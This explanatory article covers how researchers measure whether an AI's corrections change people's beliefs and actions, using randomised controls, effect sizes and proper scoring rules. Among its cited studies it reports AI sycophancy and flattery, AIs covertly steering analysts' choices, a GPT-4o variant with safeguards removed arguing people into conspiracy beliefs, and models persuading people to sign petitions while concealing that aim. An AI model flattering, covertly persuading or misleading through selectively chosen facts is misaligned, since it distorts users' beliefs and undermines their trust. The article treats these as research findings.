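# Measuring whether an AI's correction changes what people believe and do

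## What it means for a correction to work

Users sometimes bring an AI assistant a false premise or a bad plan. *Pushback* is an assistant's statement that something the user believes, assumes or has asked for is mistaken. Researchers are interested in pushback because chatbots tend to agree with users too readily, which is called sycophancy.

There are two ways to score an AI's correction. In *text-only evaluation*, a human rater or another model grades the assistant's response, often against a rubric, without measuring its effect on a user. *Outcome-based evaluation* scores a correction by what changed in the person who received it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a text-only result. Researchers repeatedly put one false statement to seven large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and counted how often each agreed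 with it. The rates ranged from 0.08% to 12.3% of a model's responses. These rates don't measure what a reader would have gone on to believe.

### From objection to benefit

Suppose a woman with a cold has half a packet of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, left over from a tooth infection. She tells an AI assistant that she plans to start the pills tonight and asks whether to take them with food. The assistant advises her not to take them, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The pills could cause side effects such as diarrhoea or a rash without helping her cold. Several things have to happen before this correction benefits her.

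| Link | In the antibiotics case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | The assistant objects to the plan | The response |
| Correctness | Antibiotics do not cure colds | The response and a medical reference |
| Understanding | She can explain why the pills would not help | Questions to her |
| Belief | She thinks that they would not help | Her stated belief before and after |
| Follow-through | She leaves the pills in the cupboard | A record of what she did |
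| Durability | She still thinks so weeks later, at her next cold | A later measurement |
| Benefit | She avoids the side effects | Her health |

A rater who has only the response can check whether the assistant objected and whether the objection is correct. Everything further down the table requires a measurement of the woman herself, and correctness sometimes does too. If she mistakes a bacterial infection for a cold, a response that is accurate about colds still misjudges her case, and a rater could not tell this from the text.

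Any of these links can hold while the next one fails. Cesi Cruz, a political scientist at the University of Michigan who studies misinformation, observes that people often keep their opinion even after they see and understand clear evidence. She attributes this more to identity and belonging than to a lack of knowledge. A quiz might show that the woman understands the point about viruses but still thinks the pills helped last time.

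People can also go along with advice that has not convinced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyse data with an AI coding agent. At each of several decisions, the agent leaned towards one of two defensible options. Participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time on the analytical decisions, but the paper does not establish whether the agent had persuaded them. Their own accounts did little to settle this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

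People's opinions of an assistant are also a poor guide to whether its corrections work. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which participants rated humanlike agents better but were more likely to obey robotic-sounding ones. Even when people follow a correction, they may not benefit from it. For example, someone who takes pills for a cold would usually recover without them.

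### How an experiment isolates the effect

Checking on the woman once, the next day, would reveal little. If she hasn't taken the pills, the objection may have changed her mind, or she may have woken up feeling better. Researchers address this problem by comparing groups. Say they recruit 400 people who believe antibiotics cure colds, and flip a coin for each person to decide who reads the assistant's objection and who reads a response of similar length on an unrelated subject. The coin flip is *random assignment*, and the people who read the unrelated response are the *control group*. Because chance alone decides who joins which group, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to ask about. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the objection is the likely cause.

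Everyone rates the belief on a scale from 1 to 7, once before reading and once after. Suppose the average rating falls by 1.5 points among those who read the objection and by 0.5 points in the control group, perhaps because answering the same question twice makes some people think again. The effect of the objection is the difference, 1 point. Whether that is a lot depends on the scale and on how widely people vary, so researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual scores:

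*d* = (average change with the correction − average change in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 2 points, *d* is 0.5 in size. Because *d* is a *standardised effect size*, results from a study with a 7-point scale can be compared with results from one with a 100-point scale. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's widely used rule of thumb is that 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

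Another 400 people would have given a slightly different figure. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repetitions of the study. With 200 people in each group, the interval around the 1-point effect runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. With 20 in each, it would run from about −0.3 to 2.3. Because that wider range includes zero, the researchers would have to report that the effect was *not statistically significant*, but this would not show that the objection had no effect.

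Published studies of AI advice include both precise and imprecise estimates. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant, 81 participants chose a diagnosis, received an AI recommendation that confirmed or contradicted it, and decided again. Over 648 trials, the change in confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 1.01 points more positive after confirmation than after contradiction. This estimate is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.15. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated effects of 17 and 23 percentage points on two of their four registered outcomes, with *p* values of 0.069 and 0.110. A *p* value is the probability of a result at least as large if there were no effect, and by convention a result is statistically significant only if its *p* value is below 0.05. Effects as large as these estimates would matter in practice, but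 the trial was too small to establish them.

The 1.01-point gap between confirmation and contradiction doesn't show whether contradiction changed people's confidence. The same gap would appear if confirmation raised confidence by a point and contradiction had no effect, or if only contradiction changed it. To tell these apart, researchers need a group that receives no verdict from the AI.

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. In it, 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them, then saw an estimate with an AI label, which the researchers had deliberately set above or below the prediction. Confidence fell afterwards, and it fell further among people who rejected the estimate. This experiment also lacked a group that received no advice,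 so it can't separate the effect of the estimate from the effect of thinking twice.

### The Michigan disagreement experiment

Atakan Atamer and Olivia Pinto led a 2026 University of Michigan experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, on what happens when an AI disagrees with people who have just made a choice. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, a reprint of the university's release, describes the design. The researchers recruited 482 US adults and gave each of them one of three hypothetical dilemmas: a conflict between a partner and family, whether to forgive a partner who cheated, or whether to voice a preference that differed from their friends'. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. They then received an AI response that agreed with their reasoning or challenged it, and the researchers measured their confidence in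 the choice and their view of the AI.

Participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it challenged them. Those it challenged were more likely to see it as machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using it for similar conversations. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports something similar from three other experiments, in which participants viewed flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A text-only evaluation would have given the Michigan AI a perfect score for objecting, even though its objections, on average, did not significantly change anything they addressed.

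The release reports that null result without effect sizes or confidence intervals. If the researchers split their sample evenly between agreement and challenge, about 240 people read a challenge, which is enough to estimate an average change to within roughly 0.13 standard deviations. A large average fall in confidence is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The average can also be near zero because some participants became less confident and others became more confident.

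The format may also have mattered. The release mentions an AI response but no chance for participants to reply. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people argued less with a partner they believed was an AI than with one they believed was human, and were easier to persuade as a result. When he and his co-author replaced the conversation with a one-way message, the AI lost this advantage. A live exchange might therefore have moved the Michigan participants further, but Tomaino compared AI with human persuaders, so his results don't show that one-way messages have no effect.

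The dilemmas raise a harder problem, because none of them had an objectively right answer. A participant might decide to forgive the unfaithful partner, read a counterargument and remain just as sure. Atamer suggests that such people may discount the AI's response, but the participant may equally have considered the same argument before choosing and found it weak. The confidence rating would be the same in both cases. One participant in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of how AI sways moral choices, defended holding firm because there is "no single right answer", and also claimed to be "unquestionably superior to AI".

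The AI also challenged the participant's reasoning, while the rating the researchers measured concerned the choice. Someone can concede that one of her reasons was poor and still keep the choice for her other reasons.

### Stating a target

The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues also dealt with questions that had more than one defensible answer. Its participants shifted a great deal, but a coin flip had determined which option the agent favoured, so the shift cannot count as improvement. For the same reason, the steadiness of the Michigan participants cannot count as failure, since their questions had no single right answer either. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual notions of over-reliance and under-reliance presuppose a ground truth. So does *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the assistant's answer when it is right and keeping one's own when it is wrong.

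Even where a right answer exists, researchers can measure the wrong thing. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people in five experiments difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. With AI available, they were correct about a third as often as without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for error reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. A researcher who aimed to raise confidence would have recorded a success, whereas a *truth-signed score*, which counts movement towards the correct answer as gain and movement away from it as loss, would have revealed the harm. In some cases, the best result of a correction is that the person admits they don't know.

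More movement is not always better. In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment, according to Salvador, among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence adjusted their prediction towards the AI estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. That is roughly how sensible people ought to treat advice of unknown quality. A study that aimed for the largest possible shift would give worse scores to people who had good reason not to move.

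Even "she changed her mind" can mean more than one thing. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 304 people, distinguishes a *belief switch*, where a person abandons their initial stance, from a *belief shift*, where the strength of their conviction changes. If the woman with the cold goes from certain that the pills will work to fairly hopeful, her belief has shifted but not switched. Researchers who count only switches would call the objection a failure, while those who count shifts would call it a partial success.

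Researchers therefore need to state a target before they can measure whether a correction worked. The target has to specify the outcome, the direction in which a good correction would move it, the comparison group and the time of measurement. In the antibiotics case, the target might be that four weeks after the conversation, people who read the objection are less likely than those in the control group to take leftover antibiotics for a cold. In the case of the unfaithful partner, a fall in confidence is hard to defend as a target. Researchers could instead test whether participants can give the best argument for the choice they rejected. Someone might do that very well after the AI's challenge without becoming any less sure of their own choice.

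## Belief change: asking before and after

When the target is a belief, researchers usually measure *belief change* as in the antibiotics example, by subtracting the control group's change in rating from the corrected group's:

effect = (after − before, corrected group) − (after − before, control group)

People's belief ratings often drift a little even when nobody corrects them. The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) describes an experiment in which some believers discussed their conspiracy theory with a chatbot and others chatted with it about something else. Belief fell by 19.4% in the first group and by 2.9% in the second, so discussing the theory accounts for a fall of about 16.5 percentage points. These figures predate a September 2026 correction to the data. After the correction, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024)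 still put the reduction at about 20% in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

### Adjusting for the first rating

Researchers often estimate the effect with a regression instead of a subtraction:

rating after = *a* + *b* × corrected + *c* × rating before + error

Here "corrected" is 1 for people who received the correction and 0 for the control group, so *b* is the correction's effect. The coefficient *c* is how many points higher the second rating tends to be for each extra point on the first.

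Subtracting one rating from the other amounts to assuming that *c* is 1. In practice *c* is usually lower, which matters when the groups start unequal by chance. Suppose *c* is 0.8, the corrected group starts at 80 and the control group starts at 76. Even if the correction does nothing, the 4-point gap will tend to shrink to 3.2 points. Subtraction would make the correction appear to lower ratings by 0.8 points, whereas the regression accounts for the shrinkage and would give an effect of zero.

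The regression is also more precise than subtracting the first rating from the second. If the two ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, subtraction reduces the variance to 40% of what it would be if researchers compared only the second ratings, and the regression reduces it to 36%. With a correlation of 0.5, subtraction doesn't reduce the variance at all, while the regression reduces it to 75%. Less variance means a narrower confidence interval from the same number of people.

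In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used this method in an experiment with 1,224 US adults. Each participant had rated at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100. Participants described the belief in their own words, a language model condensed the description into a statement, and they rated their confidence in that statement. Some then discussed the belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. Others talked with the same model about the pros and cons of working from home.

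After adjusting for the first rating, the researchers found that confidence was 13.1 points lower among those who had discussed the conspiracy theory (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7). Another 64 people left the experiment after the treatment phase began. The pattern of results stayed the same when the researchers assumed that people who left would not have changed their minds.

### Regression to the mean

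Studies of corrections tend to recruit people who hold a mistaken belief strongly, and the average rating in such a group will usually fall even without a correction. A rating reflects a person's settled opinion plus passing influences, such as her mood or a careless movement of the slider. Passing influences are more likely to have raised a very high rating than a lower one. When people answer again, those influences have changed, and the group's average moves back towards the population average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

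Its size depends on the *retest reliability* of the question, which is the correlation between two ratings by the same people when nothing has happened to change their belief. Imagine a scale on which the population averages 50, with a retest reliability of 0.8 and the same spread of ratings each time. For people selected because they scored 84, the expected second rating is:

50 + 0.8 × (84 − 50) = 77.2

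The group's average falls by 6.8 points without any correction. If researchers corrected everyone and saw the average fall from 84 to 72, they might report an effect of 12 points when the correction had caused only 5.2. People selected for scoring 16 would show the opposite change, rising to an average of 22.8 without any correction.

Researchers can account for regression to the mean by selecting participants first and then randomly assigning them to groups. The control group then regresses as much as the corrected group, so comparing the two removes the effect of regression. Researchers can also take two ratings before the correction, using one to select people and the other as the baseline, so that most of the regression happens before the measured change begins. Rabb and colleagues did something similar, selecting people by their rating of a general statement of the theory and using a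 separate rating of each person's own version as the baseline.

Regression to the mean can be small within a single session and larger later. In the antisemitism experiment, belief barely changed during the session in the control group, which discussed working from home, perhaps because people remembered their first answer. About a month later, 896 of the 1,224 participants answered again. In the group that had discussed the conspiracy theory, average confidence was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the initial fall remained. However, Rabb and colleagues estimated that only 49% of the original effect remained. They attribute most of the decay to regression to the mean in the control group, whose belief had also fallen by then.

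The same issue affects subgroups. The conversations had no significant effect on how favourably participants as a whole rated Jews, but among the 266 who started below 50, ratings rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group. The ratings of people selected for low scores would have risen somewhat anyway, so the result is informative only because the researchers compared them with similarly unfavourable people in the control group.

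### Demand effects

A *demand effect* is a change in answers that comes from participants guessing what the researchers hope to see. Someone who rates a conspiracy theory, listens to an AI argue against it and is then asked to rate it again can easily guess the purpose of the study. If she lowers her rating to be helpful, comparing her with a control group that chatted about working from home won't reveal this, because that chat gave the group no hint of what the researchers hoped to see.

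Researchers can test for demand effects by varying what participants know about the AI's aim. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. In one version, they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds. In others, they asked participants to debate the AI, had it offer facts without otherwise trying to persuade, or had it keep its explanations short. The conversations reduced belief in all of these versions. The effect disappeared only when the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

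The result from the version that announced the aim is weaker evidence against a demand effect than it seems. If participants in every version had already guessed the aim, announcing it would have made no difference, however large the demand effect was. The version without counterevidence is a better test. The AI in that version also tried to change people's minds, so participants who wanted to please the researchers had much the same hint, but belief did not fall significantly. If the groups were of similar size, each had around 160 people, so a small demand effect could still have gone undetected.

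Rabb and colleagues designed a control group for the same purpose. Its members chatted about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The message made the aim obvious without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. The full conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat alone and by 9.3 points more than the chat followed by the message, which implies that the message itself reduced belief by about 4 points.

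The researchers conclude that demand effects cannot explain their result. This conclusion is convincing for most of the 13 points, though a single message puts less social pressure on people than a partner who argues with them over several turns. Being told that a belief is dangerous might also make some people defiant, which would hide a demand effect in the others.

Participants might also defer because they think the study is about how persuasive AI is. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports an experiment with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or some other unwarranted belief. The researchers randomly described the chatbot as an AI or as a human expert. Belief fell in both cases, with no significant difference, so the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI.

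### Other reasons why answers mislead

People like to look consistent. Someone who has just typed out her reasons for a belief and rated it at 84 may be reluctant to choose 40 a few minutes later, even if she has changed her mind. This reluctance makes a correction look weaker than it was, while demand effects make it look stronger, and researchers can't assume that the two cancel out.

The usual remedy is to add a second measure that doesn't remind people of their earlier answer. The 2.9% and 19.4% falls that The Star reported came from a version of the experiment that asked about belief more indirectly. Rabb and colleagues had participants rate their own statement again, and also the general statement of the theory they had rated at the start of the study. Ratings of the general statement fell by 11.7 points relative to the unrelated chat, close to the 13.1-point fall for people's own statements.

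Some participants may claim to hold a belief as a joke or to show loyalty to a political side, and others click at random to collect their payment. A correction can't change a belief that a person doesn't hold, so including these participants lowers the measured effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) screened for them in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* by having a language model read each participant's description of a theory and their reasons for half-believing it. Anyone who wrote nonsense or something irrelevant could try again once, and the researchers excluded those who failed again.

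Screening can catch careless people but is less likely to catch someone who tells a plausible lie. Researchers can also pay for accuracy, which makes an insincere answer costly. This works only if the question has a known answer, and people will report their confidence honestly only if the payment rule rewards them for it.

Asking people about a belief before correcting it can change how they respond to the correction. Rating a belief may commit people to it, or make them notice how little evidence they have for it. Before the conversation began, Costello and colleagues asked participants for reasons to believe a theory and reasons to doubt it, which may have made them more receptive to arguments in either direction. Someone who asks an assistant about leftover antibiotics hasn't first listed reasons for and against a belief. An ordinary control group doesn't solve this problem, because its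 members are asked about the belief beforehand too.

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a remedy now known as the *Solomon four-group design*. Researchers randomly choose half of the participants to answer the first question, then randomly choose who in each half receives the correction. If the correction lowers the final rating by 10 points among people who answered the first question and by 6 points among those who did not, answering the first question has added 4 points to the effect. The design requires many more participants, partly because researchers have no first rating to adjust for in half of the sample.

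### Shifts, flips and accuracy

Once researchers trust the ratings, they have to decide which kind of change to count. To separate belief shifts from belief switches, Wu and colleagues had people rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 that could not rest at 50, so they always had to take a side. The researchers defined the shift as:

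shift = *a* × (rating after − rating before)

where *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. A positive shift is therefore a movement towards the AI's position. A switch, or flip, occurs when the rating crosses 50. A person who goes from 55 to 45 has flipped with a shift of only 10 points, while someone who goes from 95 to 55 has shifted by 40 points without flipping.

Participants gave about 7,300 pairs of ratings, and the researchers sorted them by what had changed.

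| Change after the AI response | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Flipped to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Already agreed with the AI and became more certain | 28.7% |
| Disagreed with the AI and became less certain | 9.0% |
| Did not move | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

If the researchers had counted only flips, they would have missed almost two-thirds of the movement towards the AI.

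Much of the movement away from the AI's position reflected misunderstanding rather than backlash. After each response, participants had to say which side the AI had taken, and they got this wrong 9.8% of the time. When the researchers recalculated the shares using the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share that moved away was only 12.2%. A rater who graded the response text would not know that a reader had mistaken an objection for agreement. Movement away was also more common when the AI hedged, with 553 cases after responses containing phrases such as "I'm not sure", compared with 429 after neutral responses and 425 after very confident ones.

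The experiment had no control group, and the slider displayed each participant's earlier answer, which may have encouraged them to stay near it.

A gain in accuracy is different from both a shift and a flip. On the factual claims, the share of answers on the correct side of the scale rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. But Wu and colleagues made the AI always right about the facts, so any movement towards the AI was also movement towards the truth. On the opinions, agreement with the AI rose by a similar amount, from 50.0% to 65.2%, although there was no correct answer. Real assistants are sometimes wrong, so researchers studying them need a score that separates persuasion from improved accuracy.

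### Scoring movement towards the truth

The simplest *truth-signed score* counts how many points a person moved towards the correct answer, but it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim gets the best expected score by saying she is 100% sure.

Researchers avoid this with a *proper scoring rule*, under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The best-known one is the *Brier score*:

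Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. If the woman who is 70% sure says 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100%, she expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. The truth-signed gain from a correction is the Brier score before the correction minus the Brier score after.

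In a hypothetical example, four people talk to an assistant about antibiotics. Ana and Ben believe that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant correctly objects. Carla and Dan believe that antibiotics can cause diarrhoea, which is true, but the assistant mistakenly tells them it is false.

| Person | Confidence in the claim | Movement towards the assistant | Flip | Brier score | Truth-signed gain |
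|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% → 40% | 30 points | Yes | 0.49 → 0.16 | +0.33 |
| Ben | 90% → 60% | 30 points | No | 0.81 → 0.36 | +0.45 |
| Carla | 70% → 40% | 30 points | Yes | 0.09 → 0.36 | −0.27 |
| Dan | 70% → 70% | 0 points | No | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0 |

The assistant misled Carla, and Dan was right to ignore it, but researchers who measured only how much beliefs moved would count Carla as a success and Dan as a failure. If they counted flips, they would also miss Ben, who gained more than anyone else.

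The *log score*, another proper scoring rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gives to the correct answer. Higher scores are better. Ana gave the truth a probability of 30% before the correction and 60% after, so her log score rose by 0.69, while Carla's fell by 0.56. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who is completely certain of a false claim gets a Brier score of 1 but a log score of minus infinity, so researchers who use the log score usually cap probabilities just short of 0% and 100%.

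### An AI that argues for either side

The experiments by Costello and colleagues show how much can go wrong if researchers ignore whether beliefs move up or down. The team recruited 2,724 Americans and asked them each to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept only people whose first rating fell between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instructed to argue either against the theory or for it.

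There were three versions of the study. In the first, the researchers used a modified GPT-4o without its safeguards and permitted it to lie. In the second, they used the standard model with similar instructions. In the third, they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The average changes in belief were:

| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
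|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.7 points |
| Standard | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Standard, told to be accurate | −11.2 points | +4.8 points |

With the standard model, belief moved about 12 points in whichever direction the researchers had assigned the AI to argue. Costello and colleagues mainly analysed movement in that direction, which makes sense in a study of persuasion. As a measure of correction, however, conversations for and against a theory would score nearly the same, whereas a truth-signed score would give them opposite signs. If the theory is false and a person starts at 50, the average movement against it improves her Brier score by 0.11, and the average movement in favour of it worsens her score by 0.13.

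The two directions also differed in how far individuals moved, which the averages don't show. In the version without safeguards, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Small and moderate shifts were more common among people who heard arguments for their theory.

Participants' opinions of the AI would not have revealed the problem. In the first two versions, people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Fact-checking would not have been enough either. The researchers had another model check each claim, and even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three versions. An AI can mislead people by choosing true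 facts and leaving out their context, so a rater who checks a misleading response sentence by sentence might approve it.

The study had no neutral group, which is a weakness. The gap of about 25 points between the two directions is reliable, because any drift shared by both groups cancels out, but how much each direction contributed is less certain. If everyone's rating would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the standard model's real effects were about 11 points against the theories and 14 points in favour. The small drifts in other studies' control groups suggest that the error is modest, but the claim that the AI was equally good at persuading in both directions depends on how the gap is divided.

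Truth-signed scoring also requires knowing the truth, which is harder with conspiracy theories than with arithmetic. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true and treat the ones in their study as claims with little evidence. If a theory had a 10% chance of being true, a careful person would be 10% confident in it, and an AI that lowered her confidence to zero would have lowered it too much.

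### Following a model that is sometimes wrong

Questions with verified answers avoid this difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used them in two studies of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They stated how likely they thought each answer was, discussed the question with an older OpenAI model, and then stated their probabilities again. The researchers had tested the model beforehand and chose questions so that it was right on three-quarters of them. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

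The researchers measured belief change in *log-odds*, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, and limited probabilities to between 1% and 99%. Participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would rise to 82% confidence in a right answer and 69% in a wrong one. Participants were therefore somewhat able to tell right answers from wrong ones, although the model sometimes helped them by contradicting its earlier wrong answer during the conversation.

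Accuracy rose too, from an estimated 56% to 69%. But if participants had copied the model every time, they would have been right on 75% of the questions, significantly more than the 71% they actually got right after the conversations.

The second study included a comparison with people who had no AI. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received suggestions from the model about what to look up. Their confidence in the correct answers rose considerably between the first rating and the last. Ten other people who did the research without any AI were right 73% of the time, almost the same as the two groups that had seen the model's answers (73% and 74%). Without this comparison, the rise in confidence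 might have been credited to the AI.

The comparison is rough because the researchers did not randomly assign those ten people, and with so small a group the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. It still suggests that much of the improvement came from the research.

The research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It happened even among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. This bonus rewards people for choosing the right side but, unlike a payment based on the Brier score, gives them no reason to report honestly how sure they are.

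Even a truth-signed score can mislead if researchers average it over all the questions. In the first study, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They were more accurate than the others on questions that the model got wrong, but their average Brier score was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. The other participants had deferred more confidently to a model that was right three times out of four, which improved their average score. To measure *appropriate reliance*, researchers have to report scores separately for when the model was right and when it was wrong.

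## Follow-through: what people do after being corrected

Someone who accepts a correction may still not act on it. The woman with the cold might agree that antibiotics won't help her, then take them anyway because her throat hurts. *Follow-through* means acting on a correction, for example by leaving the pills in the cupboard, revising a plan or fixing a line of code.

Researchers measure follow-through in four main ways, which the table lists in order from the measure furthest from the action to the result of the action. Suppose an assistant tells a programmer that his program will crash if a customer's order is empty.

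| Measure | In the programmer's case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | He says he will fix the program | Whether he ever does |
| Self-reported action | A week later, he says he fixed it | False or faulty memories, and answers meant to please |
| Observed action | A log shows that he changed the relevant line | Whether the change works, and why he made it |
| Finished work | The program handles an empty order | Who or what deserves the credit |

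Measures near the top take less work. Asking people what they intend to do adds one question to the end of a survey, whereas testing the finished program requires a real task and a way to grade it.

### Intentions

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured intentions in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI response that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or disapproved of it. They then rated how far they thought they were in the right, and how willing they would be to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real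 conflict from their past for eight turns with an AI set either to affirm their behaviour or to disapprove of it.

In the three experiments, people who received affirmation were about 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than people who received disapproval, gaps of 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points on a 7-point scale. The gap was smallest when participants discussed conflicts from their own lives.

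The ratings describe what participants expected to do, but nobody observed whether they made amends. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, there was no real person to apologise to. The closest measure of action was a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters from people who had received disapproval contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% from people who had received affirmation. Writing an apology takes more effort than choosing a number on a scale, but it is easier than sending one to somebody who is angry.

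These experiments, like the one on self-diagnosis, had no neutral group, so they don't show how much disapproval alone adds to willingness to repair. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral responses as affirmation.

It is also less clear that participants in the third experiment should have apologised. In the preprint, the version released before journal publication, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have been in the right, and an AI would not have helped them by making them more willing to apologise.

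Participants rated affirming responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return to the AI that gave them, even though it left them less willing to make amends. The affirming AI would therefore have done better in a satisfaction survey. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the affirming and non-affirming AIs as equally objective.

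### Reports of past actions

Researchers can contact people later and ask what they did. This gets closer to measuring behavior, but people forget, and they tend to give answers that make them look good. For example, when survey researchers check answers against official records, they find that some people who said they voted did not.

A control group solves this problem only if both groups misreport equally, and a correction can lead one group to misreport more. Suppose 30% of people in each group take leftover antibiotics for their next cold, so the correction had no effect. Everyone in the control group answers honestly, but in the corrected group, a third of those who took the antibiotics deny it because they remember that the assistant advised against it. The survey would show 20% in the corrected group and 30% in the control group, a difference due entirely to false answers.

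People can also be wrong about why they acted, as many analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues seem to have been. Asking people whether a correction influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their actions with those of a control group.

### Observed action

Records avoid many of these problems. A hospital's database shows whether a doctor changed a prescription after an alert, and a code editor can log every change a programmer makes. Corrections that advise against something are harder to track, because success means an action never happens. A researcher who finds the antibiotics still in the cupboard on Tuesday doesn't know whether the woman will take them on Wednesday or has borrowed some from a friend.

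If changes in belief predicted action, researchers could measure belief and avoid the expense of observing what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this link in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Each participant rated their support for a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of mother pigs. Most then talked for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject.

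Afterwards, participants rated their support again and had the chance to sign. To do so, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions, so on average attitudes and actions moved in the same direction.

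The researchers then asked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five AI models with three types of instruction. The second had eight versions, each with a different persuasion strategy. For each version, the researchers calculated the effects on support and on signing. If either effect could be used as a substitute measure for the other, the correlation between them should have been close to 1. It was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was significantly different from zero.

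Facts about the issue were relatively effective at changing attitudes, but not at getting people to sign. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the two raised signing by similar amounts (12 and 13 points). In the second, facts were among the most effective ways to change attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. The strategy that raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, such as appealing to emotion or helping people plan when and how they would act.

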